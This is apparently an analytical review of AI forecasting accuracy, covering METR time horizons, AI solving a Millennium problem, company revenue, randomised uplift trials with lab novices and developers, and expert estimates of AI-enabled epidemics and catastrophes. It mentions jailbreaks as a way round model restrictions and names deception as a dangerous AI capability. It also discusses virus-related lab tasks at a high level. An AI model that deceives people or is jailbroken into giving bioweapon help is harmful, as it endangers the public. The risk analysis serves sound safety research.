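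To get from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, the horizon has to double about every seven months. That is roughly the long-run pace that Cotra had thought too slow in January. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 53% chance that the doubling time would be under four months. If the 80% horizon also doubled every four months, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April to more than six hours by the end of December, compared with Todd's forecast of six hours.

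The panel's answers about later years imply an even sharper slowdown. The median expert thought that models would first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030. Growth from 3.4 to eight hours takes one and a quarter doublings, so the two medians imply a doubling time of more than two years after 2026. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, and the public by 2037. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, since the median forecaster may be a different person for each question, but it is hard to see what evidence in early 2026 pointed to such a slowdown.

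### Famous mathematical problems

In ESPAI's first round, 352 researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Forecasts from the second round, in mid-2022, were less accurate. Researchers expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay, but models did so within months.

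The largest forecasting error so far is in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, a survey of researchers at the leading AI conferences, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem of that rank in about 2054. OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution stands, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

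LEAP's experts had been less sceptical. In the late summer of 2025 they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In the reasons collected by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. People with low forecasts usually ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. They wrote that Olympiad problems have known solutions and take an afternoon, while someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it.

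The solution came about 20 months after Hassabis's statement, though from a rival company. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also predicted a solution in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at only 7%.

The forecasters who dismissed Hassabis may still get the best scores for 2027. The LEAP question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and LEAP co-author, noticed this rule, as he describes in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A forecaster who gave 2% because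 they thought AI could never do such mathematics will get the same score as Mayland for 2027, so the two can be distinguished only by their answers for 2030 and 2040.

### Who came closest?

Todd compared the groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb was that whatever a company leader expects within six months will happen in six to 18 months.

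The XPT supports ranking experts above superforecasters on AI questions. The order had changed by the 2026 LEAP survey, in which superforecasters expected slightly longer time horizons than experts did and predicted that AI would reach the eight-hour mark two years sooner. Superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's long-run importance by about twice as much as experts did between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. They may have started out behind and then learned quickly, as their reputation would suggest. They still underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

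Todd's assessment of company leaders is the weakest part of the comparison. The leaders' vague statements have no resolution criteria, so a sympathetic reader can conclude that many of them have nearly come true. Hassabis's remark about a Millennium problem fits the rule of thumb well. Dario Amodei's warning about unemployment could still come true, but Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

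Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also favours the conclusion that people were too cautious. If somebody predicts a score of 75% for 2030, a result of 94% in 2026 already proves the forecast too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. A review in October 2026 of forecasts for the end of 2026 or later will therefore find a higher proportion of underestimates among the settled forecasts than a review after the deadlines would. Forecasts for dates up to the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and their record is more mixed.

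### Explaining the low forecasts

One explanation is that people misread the shape of progress. Scores on a benchmark often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near 100%. Such a curve is easier to follow in odds, $s/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of problems solved. On the standard S-shaped curve the odds double at regular intervals, so a model that starts at 2% goes through roughly 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. The odds double once between 2% and 4% and once between 40% and 57%, even though the first step looks negligible and the second looks like a breakthrough.

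Todd gives this as a reason for the errors in some personal forecasts, where people treated a rise from 2% to 4% as two more points rather than a doubling. It does not explain the MATH forecasts of 2021. The forecasters expected the odds to double once in the first year, from 6.9% to 12.7%, and almost four times in four years, to reach 52%, which is very close to a proper S-shaped curve. The odds actually doubled almost four times in the first year, so the forecasters were right about the shape of the curve but underestimated how fast scores would rise.

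Another explanation is that progress sped up in 2024. Forecasters in early 2025 couldn't know whether the faster pace would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was a similar compromise. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that new models had continued the faster trend and that progress on coding had exceeded the group's expectations. The speed-up convincingly explains the time-horizon forecasts, especially LEAP's implied doubling time of seven months, but it can't explain the misses of 2021 and 2022, which came before it.

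Outdated starting figures also contributed to forecasting errors. The AI Digest survey gave the three companies' annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. A better estimate for the end of that year was $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same multiple to the better estimate would have given a forecast of about $21.8 billion and removed roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold in a year. The starting figure in LEAP's time-horizon question also became outdated, because METR's next result doubled it before the survey closed. But an old starting figure doesn't always lead to a low forecast. Some respondents worked from 55% on SWE-bench Verified when the record was already 71.7%, and the median forecast was still too high.

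That leaves a general tendency to expect little change, which is a good habit in most fields. The XPT's no-change formula did better than the typical participant because most of the dramatic events in the questions did not happen. Superforecasters earned their title on geopolitical questions, where the same habit often helps, but it may have made their forecasts of AI benchmarks less accurate. Some LEAP experts reasoned similarly when they noted that mathematicians had solved only one Millennium problem in 25 years. That rate is a reasonable starting point if the problem-solvers stay the same, but the forecast was about AI, a new kind of problem-solver.

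### Would a simple trend have done better?

Extending past trends would have beaten most individual forecasters and matched the group on the XPT's questions as a whole. To predict a particular AI benchmark this way, though, a forecaster first has to decide which trend to extend and over what period.

When LEAP's experts forecast FrontierMath scores in 2025, they could have used two results, about 2% at the end of 2024 and 19% the following April. A straight line through these points reaches 75% in the spring of 2026. If the odds of a correct answer instead keep multiplying at the same rate, the score reaches 75% in about August 2025. That was too early, since the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Two points are a poor basis for any trend, and the two methods give dates more than half a year apart, but both were much closer than the median expert's date of 2030.

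Forecasts of the time horizon that extend a past trend depend most on the period the trend is fitted to. The trend from 2019 to 2025 gave less than 20 hours for the end of 2026, lower than Cotra's own forecast. A trend fitted only to models since 2024 would have come closer, but fitting a line to a short run of good results in an earlier year might have produced a badly wrong forecast. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters had a starting score and only had to predict one year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the result, which would be hard for any formula to improve on.

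Forecasts based on trends also fail when progress slows. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that scores usually rise quickly to the top once they start climbing, and many expected nearly 90%, but the best result was 80.9%. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had tested, though no single model had solved all of those. Faulty problems therefore don't seem to explain the shortfall.

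### Where forecasters expected too much

In an early survey, Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated how robust programs would be at recognising altered pictures, though they greatly underestimated progress in mathematics on the same form. XPT participants also overestimated progress in carbon capture. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and carbon capture, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for carbon capture.

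Even *AI 2027* overestimated the overall pace of events but underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

The largest overestimates concern politics and culture. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents that work in teams. He also expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, but neither arrived on the scale he imagined. *AI 2027*, which he later co-wrote, predicted that China would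 centralize control of its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are still competing with each other.

Nardo's explanation is that forecasters of technical progress had graphs to extend, but nothing similar exists for how a government or the public will react. Epoch AI gives a similar reason for the errors on real-world effects in the 2025 survey, and recommends collecting more data on those effects. Revenue fits this explanation poorly, because it is easy to count and forecasters had past figures to extend, yet they were still wrong by almost half.

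## How well have experts predicted how much models help people?

Forecasters have usually underestimated how well language models would do on benchmarks, but they overestimated how much models would help people in two trials from 2025 that measured this.

A benchmark score depends on the model and on how the testers run it. Uplift, meaning how much a model helps people, also depends on the users, their tools and the time they have. Someone who already does a task well may gain little from a model, and someone who can't tell good advice from bad may gain nothing. Researchers can measure the combined effect with a randomised trial, which assigns people or tasks by chance to work with or without a model. To predict the trial's result, a forecaster has to estimate both how well people do without the model and how much it adds.

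### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of molecular biology tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Of these, 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. All participants had four hours of training in using language models, but nobody taught them how to use the laboratory equipment or told them which materials to choose.

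The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. They stand in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three, as did four of the 77 with models (5.2%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

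### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
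|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The trial's designers had been more optimistic than the panel as a whole, assuming rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when they decided how many participants to recruit.

Chance could explain the panel's error about the internet group, but not its error about the group with models. If the internet group's true success rate had been 12%, that group of 76 would have had five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. In the group with models, a rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes instead of four. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the probability of four or fewer successes would be less than 1%.

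The virologists had the largest errors on the two success rates, mostly because they overestimated the novices. They expected almost a third of novices to succeed without a model, perhaps because people who have done such work for years forget how hard it was to learn. But they also expected the smallest relative benefit from the models, which was closest to what the trial found. Their medians imply that models would make success 1.3 times as likely, compared with 2 times for the superforecasters and 2.25 times for the whole panel, though the ratio of two medians isn't necessarily the median forecaster's ratio.

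The ranking of the groups is also uncertain because the groups were small. The virologists' median for people with models was 40%, against 20% for everybody else, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 6.5% of the time if the groups did not differ. The gaps between superforecasters and the two groups of experts could more easily have arisen by chance. Parry and colleagues also repeatedly drew new samples from their forecasters. In more than 75% of the draws, superforecasters had the lowest medians, biosecurity experts came next and virologists had the highest. They call this order robust, but that seems too strong because up to a quarter of the draws produced a different one.

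A larger panel would not fully solve this, because all its members would still be forecasting the same trial. When the result is very low, people who habitually guess low will look skilled. On the XPT's benchmark questions, superforecasters guessed lower than experts and were further off.

### From the trial to the risk of an outbreak

The institute also asked the panel how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The median among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best was only slightly lower, at 0.18%.

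Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the result and each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved much closer together. Parry and colleagues attribute the agreement to the new information. But the forecasters saw the result and each other's forecasts at the same time, so some may simply have moved towards the median, as can happen in a Delphi study.

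To find out how much such trials matter, the institute asked what the outbreak risk would be if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got a different result. If only 5% of the novices succeeded, the median estimate was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, the estimate was 0.7%. If 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%. On a similar question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts' figure was 1.25%.

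These estimates lie almost on a straight line. If $s$ is the percentage of novices who succeed with a model, then

$$\text{risk} \approx 0.2\% + 0.02\% \times s,$$

which gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. The panel therefore answered roughly as if 0.2 percentage points of the risk had nothing to do with novices and models. That would make sense, since laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists also count.

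On the same line, people who had expected a success rate of 27% and then learned that it was 5.2% should have cut their risk estimates by more than half. The median estimate fell by only a third. That smaller cut is defensible, because a trial of 2025 models is weaker evidence about an outbreak in 2028 than a trial of 2026 models would be.

The panel changed its forecasts for future trials much more. After learning the result, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. That is surprisingly narrow, because four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, even before allowing for better models.

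### Experienced software developers

METR ran its trial from February to June 2025 with 16 highly skilled developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anybody can read and help improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

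The developers listed tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI tools.

| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time per task |
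|---|---|
| 34 economists, beforehand | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, beforehand | −38% |
| The developers, beforehand | −24% |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 95% range for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true effect could have been close to zero. The result is modest evidence that AI slowed the developers down, but very strong evidence against a time saving of 38%.

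The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times, and using it for months barely changed their minds. The outside experts knew the details of the trial but had little reason to study them closely, as most could earn no more than $50 for an accurate forecast.

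Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Developers expected too much of AI and may have used it where it didn't help. They also knew their code very well, so a model had less to add. The projects were large and complex, averaging more than a million lines of code, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. Finally, the models were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions.

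### Does the slowdown hold with newer models?

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. But METR struggled to find people who would work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Some developers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants didn't submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too.

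The original developers took 18% less time with AI in this trial, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the missing people and tasks are the ones that AI would have helped most. The machine-learning experts' forecast of 38% less time is at the edge of the range for the original developers, so they may have correctly predicted how AI would progress but expected it too soon.

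People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median worker reported being three times as fast. Median answers to the three questions about value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, presumably because some of the extra work was not worth much. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey.

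The median worker also predicted that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027. A repeat survey that month would measure only the workers' own estimates, which could be wrong. METR could see the output of two of the seven people who had reported the most extreme gains, and concluded that both had overstated them.

Records of what people did with AI can also overstate how much it helped them. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that tasks done with Claude Code, a coding agent, would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. This is an upper limit on the real benefit, because people use an agent for some tasks they would not have bothered to do by hand.

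A study that compares two models doesn't have to ask anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result measures progress between models on one task. It does not measure the benefit over having no AI, which the forecasters had predicted in 2025.

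### Why did forecasters expect too much?

One reason is that benchmarks leave out much of the work done in a laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Experts wrote those questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. Participants in both groups in Active Site's study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

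*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports this explanation. In that study, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17% on a set of biology tasks, which suggests that models can help novices a lot when the whole task is done on a computer.

Bad advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, held novices back in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of Active Site's trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some had recommended the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Newer models can give novices better advice in the next trial, even though they don't improve practical skill, so the panel's forecast of 7% for 2026 may be much too low.

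Software benchmarks have a similar weakness. A March 2026 METR research note found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

The novices may also have used the models badly. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded a picture, though pictures might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, perhaps because those who were struggling asked for more help. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's ability together with its users' ability to use it. They could therefore underestimate what people would achieve with more practice or better tools.

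Low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real effect, is a weaker excuse for the forecasters. Active Site's trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, because so few novices succeeded. The panel's median forecasts were that 12% of people would succeed without models and 27% with them. These imply that models would multiply the odds of success by 2.7, so the trial could have missed a relative effect as large as the panel predicted. But low power doesn't explain why the 27% forecast was far too high, or why the developer trial clearly ruled out the savings that experts had predicted.

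Forecasters have also overestimated the effects of treatments outside AI. *Forecasting Social Science* covers 100 research projects, 66 of them with known results, and 53,298 forecasts. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. The same tendency would lead people to overestimate how much any tool helps in a trial, even if they underestimated its performance on a benchmark.

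The two trials can't separate these causes. Both tested models in use between February and August 2025, one with novices in a single laboratory and the other with 16 developers who knew their projects unusually well. Neither is good evidence about trained biologists with a current model, or about programmers starting a new project.

More trials with forecasts collected beforehand would help, but such trials are slow and expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes a trial about every six months, which would give forecasters only about ten new results to learn from in five years.

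## How do experts estimate the chance of rare harms?

Nobody can run a trial to find out how often language models will help somebody start an epidemic, and historical records help little. If people caused a very deadly epidemic once every 330 years on average, a century would pass without one about 74% of the time. If the average were once every 1,000 years, that figure would be about 90%, so a century without one would be only weak evidence for the lower rate. Researchers therefore ask experts to judge such risks, usually in two steps.

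Researchers first ask experts for the probability of a harm as things stand. They then ask for a conditional forecast, which is the probability if something specific happens, such as a model passing a difficult test or a government requiring a safeguard. The difference between the two answers gives a government some idea of which test results should worry it and which safeguards are worth having, which it couldn't learn from a single figure such as 0.3%.

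### An epidemic in 2028

The largest such study on biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two. Everyone then estimated the chance again under thirteen scenarios, each of which assumed that models had reached a given level of ability by the first quarter of 2026.

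The median expert put the risk as things stood at 0.3%. In one scenario, a model does as well as the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on what has gone wrong in virology experiments. The median expert put the risk in that case at 1.5%, and the generalists' answers were similar. According to *AIs Are Expert Level at Many Virology Skills*, virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on the test's questions from their own specialties.

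In another scenario, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The institute then added two safeguards to the scenario. First, AI companies would keep their leading models' weights (the numbers a model consists of) private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions). Second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. With both safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

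Most of the experts expected models to reach the abilities in these scenarios between 2030 and 2040, and most participants expected the virology result after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped create the test, then compared OpenAI's o3 model with the teams and found that it could match the best team by April 2025. Models had probably also reached the level described in a second scenario, which involved writing long answers about creating biological threats.

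An expert who gave the two median answers should therefore have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. It is unclear how many did. When the institute later asked a different panel a similar question for Active Site's laboratory trial, the median answer was again 0.3%. Those forecasters may not have heard about o3's result, or they may have doubted that it meant much outside an exam. That doubt would have been reasonable, since the trial later found that models of about the same age gave novices no clear benefit.

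Oddly, a test result produced a slightly higher estimate than the influenza scenario, in which half of all non-experts can already make a virus. Experts may have thought a model that good at virology would mostly help trained scientists, who worried them more than novices did. But some of the other scenarios raised the estimate by about the same amount, so experts may have given roughly the same answer to anything that sounded alarming. Someone who answers thirteen such questions in a row may also feel expected to change their estimate. The institute could measure this effect by giving each expert only one scenario, chosen at random.

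Reading the experts' reasons would help, but a good explanation of how to start an epidemic could also help somebody start one. The organisers of the XPT, the institute's 2022 tournament, worried about this too. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they kept questions about catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens out of the group discussions and asked for numbers without written reasons. Another approach is to estimate the parts of the risk separately, as *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does for attacks by one person.

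### Do the figures fit together?

A conditional forecast limits what else a person can consistently believe. Let $c$ be the probability that the condition comes true, $r_1$ the risk if it does and $r_0$ the risk if it doesn't. The overall risk $r$ is then a weighted average:

$$r = c\,r_1 + (1-c)\,r_0$$

Since $r_0$ can't be less than zero, $c\,r_1$ can't be more than $r$. For the two median answers in the virology scenario, this means that

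$$c \le \frac{r}{r_1} = \frac{0.3\%}{1.5\%} = 20\%.$$

An expert can therefore hold both views only if they think there is at most a 20% chance that models will match the top team by early 2026. The 20% figure assumes no risk at all if models fall short, so the real limit is lower. If the expert puts that risk at 0.2%, the chance that models match the team has to be about 8%. An expert who thought models had an even chance of matching the team, and put the risk at 1.5% if they did, would need an overall risk of at least 0.75%.

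Experts who expected the virology result after 2030 probably gave it a small chance of happening by early 2026, so their answers could well have been consistent. But that consistency depended on a belief about AI progress that turned out to be wrong.

The formula also shows that the 0.3% already includes some chance that the condition comes true, so it is not the risk without AI. If an expert gives the condition a 10% chance, the risk if it doesn't come true is about 0.17%, and 1.5% is nine times as high. The fivefold increase from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore understates the difference in risk the expert sees between the two cases.

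Group medians don't have to obey the formula. In this invented panel, all three people are consistent:

| | Chance of the condition | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Omar | 40% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Lena | 10% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Median | 40% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

In the bottom row, a 40% chance of a 1.5% risk already contributes 0.6 percentage points, twice the overall risk of 0.3%. That row breaks the rule because it combines Omar's answers with Ines's. To test experts for consistency, an analyst has to ask each one for the chance of the condition as well as the two risks, and then check each person's answers separately.

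### Why a conditional forecast is not an estimate of cause

Suppose an expert thinks the risk of an epidemic is 1.5% if AI is progressing quickly and 0.2% if it is progressing slowly, and that models will pass the virology test only if progress is quick. If a model passes, the expert would put the risk at 1.5%. If a company then trained its model to refuse virology questions, the expert might still say 1.5%, because the danger comes from everything else that quick progress makes possible. Passing the test is evidence that progress is quick, but it does not necessarily add any risk.

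LEAP's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, contains an unusually clear example. The panel forecast the losses from cyber-enabled crime that people report to the FBI under LEAP's slow scenario for 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and its rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for experts:

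| Progress by 2030 | Losses in 2026 | Losses in 2028 | Losses in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The two forecasts for 2026 differ by $6 billion, even though what AI can do in 2030 can't affect crime in 2026. The experts presumably reasoned that if AI is very powerful by 2030, it was probably already improving quickly in 2026. Similar reasoning could explain some of the 52% difference in 2031. The institute acknowledges that its scenarios only "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

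Both forecasts for 2031 look low compared with the recent trend. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and if they kept doubling every three years, they would pass $80 billion in 2031. That is more than the median expert expected even with rapid progress, although experts gave a one in four chance of at least $93 billion. Losses rarely double for that long, but many panelists named AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalized messages, as a main reason to expect more fraud.

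The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% in the biology study is hard to interpret for similar reasons. If major economies have agreed to check orders for DNA, they may have competent governments, or they may have just had a bad scare. The checks would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so 0.4% should be compared with the risk with checks but without the new AI ability, which could be well below 0.3%. The figure also covers a package of measures, so it doesn't show which to adopt first.

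Better wording can remove some of this ambiguity. The question could specify that a government introduces the checks because of a trade agreement, with no recent incident and no other change in policy. Experts would then have less reason to treat the law as evidence about the rest of the world, though they would still have to imagine its effects.

### From 50 deaths to 800 million

The panel's estimates in the ninth wave varied greatly with the size of the harm. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These figures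 are rough because the product of two medians may differ from the median of the experts' combined estimates.

The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, while transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. The superforecasters' figure was higher than the experts', although superforecasters gave much lower estimates of existential risk in the institute's earlier work. They seem to doubt that AI will wipe people out, but not that it will be involved in a serious accident.

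The panel also considered a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths. The median expert gave these probabilities for a catastrophe of that size caused by AI:

| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. The large difference by 2100 is surprising because AI that is only a capable assistant in 2030 could still surpass people in 2040, leaving 60 years for something to go wrong. The panelists' written reasons partly explain it. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come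 first and push governments to act before a disaster killed 10% of the population.

For catastrophes from any cause by 2100, the median expert said 15% if AI progress is rapid. To find AI's share of the total risk, the institute divided each person's estimate for AI by the same person's estimate for all causes, then took the median of the results. This avoids the problem with Ines and Omar. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some experts who gave a high share thought AI would be so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Their estimates for AI may therefore include pandemics and wars in which it plays only a small part.

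### A panel with much higher estimates

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher figures from a Delphi study of 272 people in 37 countries who work on AI risk. The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons. It ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Between rounds, participants saw written reasons that had been summarised with the help of AI.

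For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Assuming that companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average chance of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21.0% for people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures in place, both fell to about 12%, and the average for every risk was still at least 5%.

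These four estimates use the word "risk" for very different things:

| Estimate | What counts | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology study | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% (median) |
| LEAP, harm event | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | To 2031 | About 16% (from two medians) |
| LEAP, catastrophe with rapid progress | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity | To 2030 | 1% (median) |
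| Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm of another kind | September 2025 to September 2030 | 21% (mean) |

Much of the difference between the 1% and 21% estimates comes from how the studies define a catastrophe. LEAP's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi study's. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about earlier forecasting tournaments, which used a threshold of about 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

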